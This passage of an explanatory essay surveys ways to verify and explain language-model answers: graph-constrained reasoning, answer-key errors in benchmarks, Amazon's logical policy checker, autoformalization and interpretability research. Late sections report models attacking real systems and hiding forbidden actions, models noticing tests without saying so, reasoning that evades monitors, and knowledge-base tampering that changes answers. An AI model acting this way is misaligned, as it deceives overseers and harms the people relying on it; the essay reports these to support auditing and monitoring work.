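2. It writes each path as text and stores the texts in a prefix tree, where paths with the same beginning share a branch until they differ.
3. A language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task, writes a path one token at a time. At each step, the tree rules out every token that would not continue a stored path.
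4. When the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a candidate answer.
5. A general model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, reads the ten most probable paths with their candidate answers and writes the final answer.

In symbols, the probability of a path with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on is

P(path | question) = Πᵢ P(wᵢ | question, earlier tokens) × C(wᵢ | earlier tokens),

where C is 1 if some stored path continues with wᵢ and 0 if none does.

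When asked "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?" without the restriction, the model wrote a path through a daughter called Mabel Rose, who is not in the graph, to a woman who is not his wife. Suppose that after "Niall Ferguson → children →" the model had given "Mabel" a probability of 0.6 and "Thomas" 0.3. The tree multiplies the probability of "Mabel" by 0 and that of "Thomas" by 1, so only "Thomas" remains possible. With the restriction, the model wrote the path through Thomas Ferguson to Ayaan Hirsi Ali, the correct answer.

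But the path shows only that the two have a child together, not that they are married. If the child were from an earlier marriage, a path of the same form would lead to a former wife. Luo and colleagues' introductory example has the same gap. From "Alice is married to Bob" and "Bob is the father of Charlie", they infer that Alice is Charlie's mother, although she could be his stepmother.

### Benchmark results and the claim of zero hallucination

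Luo and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions about facts in Freebase. WebQSP has 1,628 test questions, and CWQ, which is harder, has 3,531. The table shows how often the output included at least one correct answer.

| Method | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| ChatGPT, most common answer from several attempts | 83.5% | 56.0% |
| Best earlier system using the graph | 90.7% | 69.5% |
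| Graph-constrained reasoning with ChatGPT | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| Graph-constrained reasoning with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 75.8% |

The scores depend on answer keys that contain many errors. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports that inspectors checked 100 questions from WebQSP and 300 from CWQ, and judged only 52% and 49% of the recorded answers correct, respectively. They also found trivial and ambiguous questions. If 48% of WebQSP's recorded answers are faulty, a system that matches the key on 92% of questions must match a faulty answer on at least 40% of all questions. Comparisons between methods may still be fair because all are scored against the same key, but a score of 92% does not mean that the system answers 92% of the questions correctly.

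Luo and colleagues also report "zero reasoning hallucination", which they define as every generated path being in the graph. This held for 100% of the correct answers they checked because the design prevents the model from writing any other path. The claim doesn't cover the final answer, which the general model writes without restriction. On CWQ, even the better version gave no correct answer to 24% of the questions, although all its paths were in the graph.

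A path can be in the graph and still be irrelevant or out of date, and one of the listed failures shows both problems. Asked which electorate Anna Bligh represents, the system followed a path from Bligh to a government position and then to that position's jurisdiction, and answered "Queensland". Those facts are in the graph, but they concern a different office from the one in the question. The benchmark's answer, South Brisbane, was correct only until Bligh left parliament in 2012, so a system that found and correctly cited the right path would still have given an outdated answer.

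The model may also have the answer in memory already. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unrestricted model wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the answer can't have come from the path. With the restriction, both the path and the answer gave Mobile, which looked like sound reasoning from a fact. But the output doesn't show whether the model used the path this time or relied on memory again.

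This may be common. When Luo and colleagues removed the restriction on CWQ, accuracy hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers still came with a path that was in the graph. On WebQSP, accuracy did fall, so the restriction sometimes improves the answers and not only the citations.

### Whether the answer depends on the path

Researchers can test whether a model uses the facts it receives by removing them or replacing them with others. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) did this with 125 questions and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained the relevant part of a knowledge graph, an unrelated part or no facts. The instructions either let the models add their own knowledge or told them to use only the facts provided. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how closely the wording of each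 answer matches the recorded answer.

| Facts in the prompt | Own knowledge allowed | Only the provided facts |
|---|---|---|
| The right part of the graph | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| An unrelated part | 0.231 | 0.005 |

The columns can't be compared when the facts are right, because the two instructions also asked for different answer formats, which affect the score. Within the first column, the right facts more than double the score, so the models do use them. But with unrelated facts in the prompt, the models still scored about three quarters of what they scored with no facts, and those correct answers came from memory.

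The stricter instruction nearly eliminates answers from memory, but it makes the models depend on whoever maintains the graph. Canedo found that the models did not detect a wrong set of facts, and warns that anyone who can write to the knowledge base can change answers without any visible sign in the prompt. A path check would not catch this, because the false fact would be in the graph.

Canedo also held the prompt at 50 facts, kept the ones needed for the answer, and replaced the others with more and more unrelated material. This changed the score by only 0.003. Asking for the evidence before the answer slightly improved the cited evidence but slightly lowered accuracy, so measuring citation quality does not replace measuring accuracy.

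An auditor can run the same kind of test on a single answer. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes one element of a knowledge-graph path at a time and runs the question again. In a medical example, removing oligohydramnios (too little amniotic fluid) changed the final answer, which is evidence that the answer depended on that fact. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the fact, or used it the first time and relied on memory the second.

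Asking the model where its claims come from is less reliable. The model in *KG-TRACES* (2025) tags each claim as taken from the knowledge graph or inferred. A judge that saw the graph paths but not the tags found support for 81.0% of the claims tagged as coming from the graph, so nearly one in five had the wrong tag or misstated the path.

### Missing facts

Knowledge graphs are never complete. Luo and colleagues' system restricts the model to writing paths from the graph, so the model writes one even when none leads to the answer. The system answered "Ken Barlow" when asked who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*, because the graph did not contain the actor.

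Missing facts reduce accuracy more in some parts of a knowledge graph than in others. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed about 30% of the supporting facts for 1,050 questions in four ways. Accuracy fell most when they removed facts next to the answer. Removing facts around the subject of the question often made no difference and sometimes improved accuracy. The number of missing facts is therefore a poor guide to reliability. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) likewise found that accuracy did not fall steadily as its graphs became sparser.

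Wang and colleagues add that a score can drop because the system lost evidence it needed, failed to use the evidence that was left, or gave a good answer in words that the scoring did not recognise. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* that many benchmark questions can be answered directly from facts already in the graph, so a high score may reflect looking things up rather than reasoning.

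Some systems fill gaps in a knowledge graph by having a model add facts. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) studies this by deleting facts from the graphs for WebQSP and CWQ and letting the systems restore them. It measures separately whether each restored fact is correct and whether a passage of source text supports it. Some are correct but have no supporting passage. A later path check would treat these facts like any other entry, though their only source may be a model's memory. An auditor would need the graph to record where each fact came from.

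### Amazon's policy checker

A knowledge graph can supply the fact that a flight left five hours late, but whether the passenger should get a refund depends on rules, which companies usually write in ordinary language. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates such rules into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against them. Amazon sells it as Automated Reasoning checks. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the system works.

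The first stage runs once for each policy. Software splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables, such as "whether the day is in the low season", and rules that connect them. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document became 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. People can inspect, test and correct the rules, but the system also works without this step.

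The second stage happens for every answer. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver then compares the translations. The confidence in a translation is the share of the three that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. By default, all three must agree, and if they don't, the system abstains. Otherwise, the solver tests the claim against the policy's rules, M:

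| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | P contradicts M |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave open whether C is true |

Only a verdict of "valid" counts as acceptance. The solver also returns the rules behind the first three verdicts, so that someone else can repeat the proof. For "satisfiable", it returns one situation in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong.

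### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the checker with a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in packs of five, at $0.60 per credit. Each credit is worth a dollar towards admission, and credits can cover up to half the fee. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the visitor's final spending.

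A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough. The obvious calculation gives the same result. Taking 40% off $37.50 leaves $22.50, adding the fee brings it to $32.50, and adding tax brings it to $35.75. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer for this reason.

The solver found another way to pay. With credits, the discount is 25%, so admission costs $28.125, or $38.125 with the $10 fee. Fifteen credits cost $9 and cover $15 of this. The visitor pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so she can afford admission with six cents left.

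The checker's verdict was "satisfiable", which means undecided, so it did not accept the chatbot's "no". That was safe, but the checker should have found the answer wrong, because the visitor asked whether she can get in, and she can. The translation lost the meaning of "can" by treating the number of credits as an unknown fact about her, although she is free to choose that number. The same translation would also have left a correct "yes" undecided. The checker's logic cannot directly express "there is some way of paying", because An and colleagues left out the operators for "some" and "all", reasoning that policies written for people rarely need complicated uses of them.

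### What 99% soundness means

In logic, a sound checker never accepts an invalid claim. Amazon's researchers use the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong acceptances / all decisions).

The system was tested on 563 questions and answers about written policies, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. It wrongly accepted an answer in ten of them, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

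The denominator includes every answer that the checker did not accept, so a checker that accepts nothing would score 100%. A user who sees an accepted answer needs to know the system's precision, the share of accepted answers that are valid. The system accepted 179 answers, of which 169 were valid, so its precision was 94.4%. Its recall, the share of all valid answers that it accepted, was only 14.9%.

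An and colleagues explain the difference between soundness and precision. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request ends in a wrong approval. That is a sensible measure for those companies, but precision is more relevant to a chatbot user who has just read "you qualify for a refund".

Both rates depend on how often the chatbot is right. The table applies the measured error rates to a million answers a day.

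| Chatbot answers that are valid | Valid answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Soundness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74,700 | 9,000 | 99.1% | 89.3% |
| 67%, as in the test | 100,100 | 5,900 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 95% | 142,000 | 900 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

If the mix of answers were the same as in the test, the checker would also reject about 570,000 valid answers a day. An and colleagues regard these as answers to revise or pass to a human agent, not as failures. Approving a tenth of answers automatically may be worthwhile for a bank that now has people review every one, but a company that wants its chatbot to work without staff would gain little.

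Ten errors are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if all 1,689 decisions were independent, the true soundness could be slightly below 99%. Each question was repeated three times, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

### Comparison with language-model judges

A language model can also check answers directly by reading the policy and giving a verdict. An and colleagues compared several models used this way with their own system and with LINC, an earlier method that also translates text into logic.

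| Checker | Valid accepted | Wrong accepted | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judgements agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
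| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

Only Amazon's system and LINC reach the target of 99%, and LINC couldn't translate 696 of the 1,689 cases. But much of the advantage over the judges comes from accepting fewer answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 671 answers, of which 7.3% were wrong. If it had accepted only a random 179 of those, about 13 would be wrong and its soundness would be 99.2%. The logical checker made ten errors, which is not clearly better than 13.

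The stronger argument for the logical checker is that the solver's verdict comes with the formulas and rules it used. A reviewer can check whether the formulas match the words, and another program can repeat the proof. A judge's explanation is more text from a language model, and in the park example two models gave fluent explanations for a wrong verdict.

The first three rows also show that requiring three translations to agree cut wrong acceptances from 27 to 10 and valid ones from 317 to 169. If the three translators made unrelated mistakes, they would almost never make the same one, and requiring agreement would remove nearly all the translation errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from wording that misleads all three translators. Others may come from the policy's rules, which the system translates only once, so a faulty rule could cause a wrong acceptance even if all three translations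 of the answer were correct.

### Meaning lost on the way into logic

The refund policy of the airline Ryanair shows how a rule goes wrong. Early in the document, it states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund. Exceptions appear much later, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation produced two separate rules:

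- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

A person reads the second rule as an exception to the first. In logic, both rules apply, so a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated gets a refund and also doesn't get one. The checker rejected the correct answer as "impossible" and returned the two rules, which made the fault easy to find. Any conclusion follows from contradictory statements, including "the passenger is owed a million euros", so the checker has to look for contradictions before anything else.

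Other losses come from ambiguity in the original text. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes people who took the flight anyway. Three translators could all agree on the wrong reading, and only someone who knows what the airline meant can settle the question.

An and colleagues measured the effect of human corrections on 62 statements about this policy. Before the corrections, the checker accepted 11 valid statements and two wrong ones. After several hours of correcting the rules, it accepted 20 valid statements and no wrong ones, so its recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. The improvement is large, but the test included only 18 wrong statements, so the true rate of accepting wrong statements could still be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence). Only about a third of the test cases were kept out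 of the correction process, so the result may also overstate how well the corrected rules work.

In another experiment, An and colleagues came closer to measuring what the translation leaves out by giving a panel of language-model judges the extracted rules instead of the original documents. The judges accepted 24.7% of valid answers, down from 29.0%, so the rules had apparently lost some of the information needed to recognise valid answers. The judges also wrongly accepted fewer answers, 18 instead of 26.

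The checker's feedback can help a chatbot rewrite a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of accepted answers from 9% to 46%. But each round also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. On the main test set, ten rounds raised the share from 10.5% to 23.6%, and the panel of judges rejected roughly two in five of the answers the checker accepted by then. The judges also reject most valid answers, so those answers may have been valid, but the disagreement is a reason to have people check a sample of revised answers. An and colleagues made the test set's wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a "yes", and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistake.

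### Checking the translation itself

Researchers have proposed several ways to catch a bad translation into logic without a human expert. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the method tries to find and repair the faulty step. They tested it on the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code.

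Agreement between the two formulas is some evidence of a good translation, but the method can miss an omission in the first step. If the first formula leaves out the exception for denied boarding, an accurate English version of it will too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will match. A person or another model still has to compare the English version with the original text.

In other systems, a formal guarantee begins only after the risky step:

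- *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns instructions for AI agents into access rules in a language called Cedar. Exact checks find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A language model judges whether the rules mean what the instructions meant.
- *interwhen* (2026) produces checking code with a machine-checked proof that the code matches a specification. A language model writes the specification from the policy, so the proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy.
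- Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, translate requirements into temporal logic, which can express statements such as "the alarm stays on until someone resets it". The last step preserves the structure of an intermediate form by construction, but a neural network still has to produce that intermediate form from English.

These guarantees are useful because they leave only one step to check. But reports that a system's rules are "verified" may refer only to the easier steps.

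Akinfaderin and Subramanian's *VERAFI* (2025), short for Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence, answers questions about company accounts but does not verify its answers, despite its name. Amazon's software translates accounting rules into logic, but VERAFI then puts the rules into the model's prompt as guidance, and no solver checks the answer. Factual correctness rose from 52.4% for a system that only retrieves documents to 94.7% for VERAFI. The rules contributed 4.3 percentage points of this gain, and most of the rest came from letting the model use tools such as a calculator. The gain may well be real, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

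Other developers give up proof to cover more kinds of rules. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that existing logical encodings can't count events in a conversation, make one question depend on the answer to another, or repeat a check on passages chosen during evaluation. Their system compiles a policy into a Python program that sends narrow questions to small language models. For a rule such as "transfer the customer after three requests for a human", a small model would judge whether each message is a request, and the program would count the requests. A stronger model reads the policy and labels new test cases designed to expose mistakes in the program.

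Mazza and Levi report that their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared on four tasks, and that its verdicts were much steadier than those of large reasoning models. The count in such a program is exact, but a neural network makes each judgement that goes into it, just as DeepProbLog's rules depend on a network to recognise digits. Since a language model also supplies most of the labels, the program may repeat that model's errors in interpreting the policy.

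### A checked answer and the reasons behind it

Amazon's checker needs only the text of the question and answer, so unlike methods that read a model's internal states, it works on a model of any size, even one that its users can't inspect. Graph-constrained reasoning needs control over how the path-writing model selects tokens, but the general model that writes the final answer can be closed. Better language models should also improve the translations, so these checkers may benefit from progress that makes other methods harder to use.

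But this guarantee is narrower than the one for VIPER's Pong player, because the solver checks each answer separately. Accepting a thousand refund answers doesn't guarantee that the next one will follow the rules. The check also shows only whether the conclusion follows from the rules. The solver would return the same proof whether the chatbot applied the policy, remembered a similar case or guessed what the customer wanted to hear.

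Checking the model's written reasoning only partly closes this gap. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into logic and tests whether it follows from the earlier steps and stated premises. This can expose a correct answer that rests on a bad argument. An argument that passes is valid but may not be how the model reached its answer.

The reasons behind a model's answer may not matter to a customer who wants to know whether a refund is due, but they matter to an auditor who wants to predict how the model will behave where no written rule applies, or who suspects that it is misleading people. For example, a chatbot could discourage claims by mentioning only the refunds that a customer can't have. Each statement would follow from the policy, so a checker that tests statements one by one would accept them all.

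## How much of a large model can be explained completely

To predict how a model will behave where no written rule applies, an auditor has to know how it reaches its answers. A complete explanation of the network would supply that knowledge, but so far researchers can fully explain only tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has released a collection of small networks as test cases, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Hilton (2026) writes in *AlgZoo* that the largest one ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They still can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.

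### A network with ten weights

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network takes in n numbers one at a time and updates its d neurons after each. It has d weights for the incoming number, d² for the neurons' previous values, and nd for turning the final values into one score per position. A network with four neurons for lists of three numbers therefore has 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 weights, and one with sixteen neurons for lists of ten has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432.

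A network with two neurons needs only ten weights to handle lists of two numbers, few enough to set by hand. The numbers are labelled x₁ and x₂, and the neurons A and B. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. Each neuron replaces a negative sum with 0, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

1. After the first number, A = max(0, x₁) and B = max(0, −x₁), so A − B always equals x₁.
2. After the second number, the new A is max(0, x₂ − A + B) = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the new B is max(0, −x₂ + A − B) = max(0, x₁ − x₂).
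3. The new A is the score for the first position, and the new B is the score for the second.

For the list 0.5, −0.3, the first step gives A = 0.5 and B = 0. The second gives A = 0 and B = 0.8, so the network picks the second position, which is correct. The algebra holds for every pair of unequal numbers, so we know without running the network that it is right 100% of the time.

Hilton calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate because it is derived from the network's structure, not from its results on examples. In ARC's view, an explanation of a network is a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. Such estimates can be poor. For example, if a network chooses among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis.

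ARC's standard for full understanding, called surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose the ten-weight network is tested on 1,000 lists and gets every one right. Without an explanation, each right answer is as surprising as a correctly guessed coin flip, so the total surprise is 1,000 bits. The algebra removes this surprise but relies on a coincidence in the weights. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible networks, and only 18 of them make this comparison correctly. The surprise of finding such a pattern by chance is log₂(59,049/18) ≈ 11.7 bits.

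An explanation is complete if its total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking one of the 18 working networks out of 59,049 takes 11.7 bits, which equals the total surprise of the algebraic explanation, so that explanation is complete. A trained network is much harder to explain completely because its weights are rarely whole numbers and it usually makes some mistakes, which the explanation must also cover.

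ARC also uses an easier test, which compares the mechanistic estimate with random sampling. If a network is right 95% of the time, estimating its accuracy by running it on 1,000 random lists typically gives an error of about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some procedure can always do this, given suitable advice about the network. For the 432-parameter network, Hilton says even matching sampling would be a major research breakthrough, and no one seems to have announced such a result since January.

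This result is sobering because an estimate is less demanding than the compact proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote. An estimate can be made by assuming that a network's small leftover terms mostly cancel, while a proof has to allow for the worst case. ARC is interested in the method partly because of rare failures. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, and a good estimate from the weights might need far fewer.

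### Taking apart 67 million weights

Other researchers accept less complete explanations and apply them to larger models. The interpretability company Goodfire split each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of rank-one pieces (Goodfire, *Paper Summary*, May 2026). Each piece turns its input x into (v · x)u, which is a fixed output u scaled by how well x matches a pattern v.

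Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original matrix. At the same time, a second network learns to predict which pieces matter for a given prompt and to select as few as possible. The procedure then searches for the combination of remaining pieces whose full or partial removal does the most damage, and training reduces that damage. This produced only about 10,000 pieces for all 24 matrices in the model.

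Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in countless ways, so the exact sum is not evidence of a good explanation. Steerling-8B's exact decomposition wasn't either, for the same reason. The search for damaging combinations is much better evidence, because it tests whether the model still works without the pieces that the explanation leaves out.

Goodfire also tested the pieces by editing one that responded to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". After Goodfire changed that piece's output to the direction for the letter "o", the model completed every emoticon as a shocked face. The edit's side effects on other text were about as low as those of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning did somewhat better.

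Goodfire can draw a graph of the pieces of a model involved in a single prediction. In "the princess lost her crown", one path carries a signal for "female" from "princess" through attention, and another detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of object pronouns. Together they lead the model to predict "her". The paths are easy to follow, but the graph covers only one word in one sentence and only roughly approximates how strongly the pieces affect one another. Ten thousand pieces form about 50 million pairs that could affect one another. Goodfire expects the method to need further refinement before it works on larger models.

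### Sixteen concepts per token

A third project aims only to predict what the model will do, without explaining its weights. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that answers questions about Llama 3.1 8B from the model's activations. It puts a concept bottleneck in the tool instead of the model.

An encoder compares the activation at each token with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest matches. A decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable add-on, receives these concepts and a question in plain English. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it keeps must be useful for many questions. In the first stage of training, the encoder compresses 16 tokens of web text and the decoder predicts the next 16. In the second, the decoder learns to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user,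 such as their job or marital status.

Huang, Choi and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 such attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. They compared it with LatentQA, an earlier tool whose decoder receives the whole activation. Once the first stage had covered 36 million tokens, the two were about equally accurate, so reducing the activation to 16 concepts had little effect on accuracy in this task, though it reduced performance on some more complex ones.

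More training also made the concepts easier to describe, but progress began to level off at around 100 million tokens, and sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook the concepts. During a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing, until the researchers added a loss that revived unused ones and kept over 90% active.

In principle, an auditor can trace each of the decoder's answers to a few concepts. The concepts' labels are automatically generated descriptions of the text that activates them, and these labels can be misleading. In one example, hidden instructions implied that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The concepts that helped the decoder identify the user's gender were labeled as relating to the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. The concepts evidently carried information about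 gender, but an auditor who trusted the labels would look for people with those names.

A second example is closer to what auditors want. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, while the decoder cites legal liability. Concepts related to liability are active in Llama at the time. Huang, Choi and colleagues suggest that liability influences the refusal, but they describe such uses of the decoder as speculative. One could test the idea by suppressing those concepts in Llama and checking whether it still refuses.

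### Does each neuron have one job?

Goodfire's pieces and the decoder's concepts both exist because most researchers thought individual neurons were unreadable. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

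Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped publish some of the original evidence for superposition. A neuron in a modern language model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

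On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and expanded to others related to it. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

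*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this would raise perplexity by about 6%.

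AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and a second model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons combine unrelated meanings.

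Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. It found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

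These findings don't all measure the same thing. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score for "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its triggers include unrelated subjects, but its effect on the output is the same for both. An existing automatic description of the neuron, written from its triggers, does not mention "John", so an auditor who searched the descriptions for that name would miss this neuron.

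The clearest answer so far comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token when each model's loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models need more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
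|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post adds that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one group of neurons, which every token passes through. If that group is counted, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because the model sorts tokens into groups, so that a neuron receives only similar tokens. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two other models but had not yet tested the one Goodfire used.

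None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. The evidence for that claim is good enough to make neurons worth studying directly. But even if the claim is right, a model with a million neurons has two million poles, and nobody understands 2–4% of them, or 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

### From readable neurons to an algorithm

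Knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't tell an auditor what the whole network computes. In the ten-weight network, for example, neuron A ends up active when the second number is larger, and B when the first is larger. Suppose training had left one weight slightly wrong, so that A subtracts only 0.9 times a positive first number. For the list 1.00, 0.97, A would come out at 0.07 and B at 0.03, so the network would pick the first position, although the second number is smaller.

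The label "active when the second number is larger" still fits neuron A on most lists. But when both numbers are random values between 0 and 1, the network now gets 2.5% of lists wrong, all with nearly equal numbers. The errors depend on the exact weights and on how A's value compares with B's, and neither label includes this information. ARC's standard would reveal the omission, because an estimate of 100% accuracy would be wrong.

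In a large model, neuron labels fall much further short of explaining the algorithm. The biggest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons to produce one token, so a list of their labels would be as long as several novels. The labels describe strong activations better than weak ones, and they leave out the attention heads that carry information between tokens. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A reader could therefore recognise the concepts behind a fact without knowing how the model combines them, much as with the role-and-filler equation for GPT-OSS-20b.

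AI systems can do much of this work. Agents already write the neuron descriptions, and GPT-6 Astra has recovered rules from the raw weights of small networks. This makes explanations easier to find and test but, as with compact proofs, not necessarily shorter.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal the workings of an AI model, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from this goal, which it had long pursued by splitting networks into components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to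 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect activations could catch what a model doesn't write down.

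Anthropic has made more progress with translating activations into text than with complete explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one translation tool. A copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

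Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped auditors find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents trying to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without it.

The confirmation matters because training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, and doesn't explicitly reward them for being true or even readable. This makes leakage possible, since the two copies could come to use a word in a way that no human reader would expect. Lindsey writes that activation-to-text tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

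### The case for each approach

In December 2025, before Anthropic changed course, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was making a similar move, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results.

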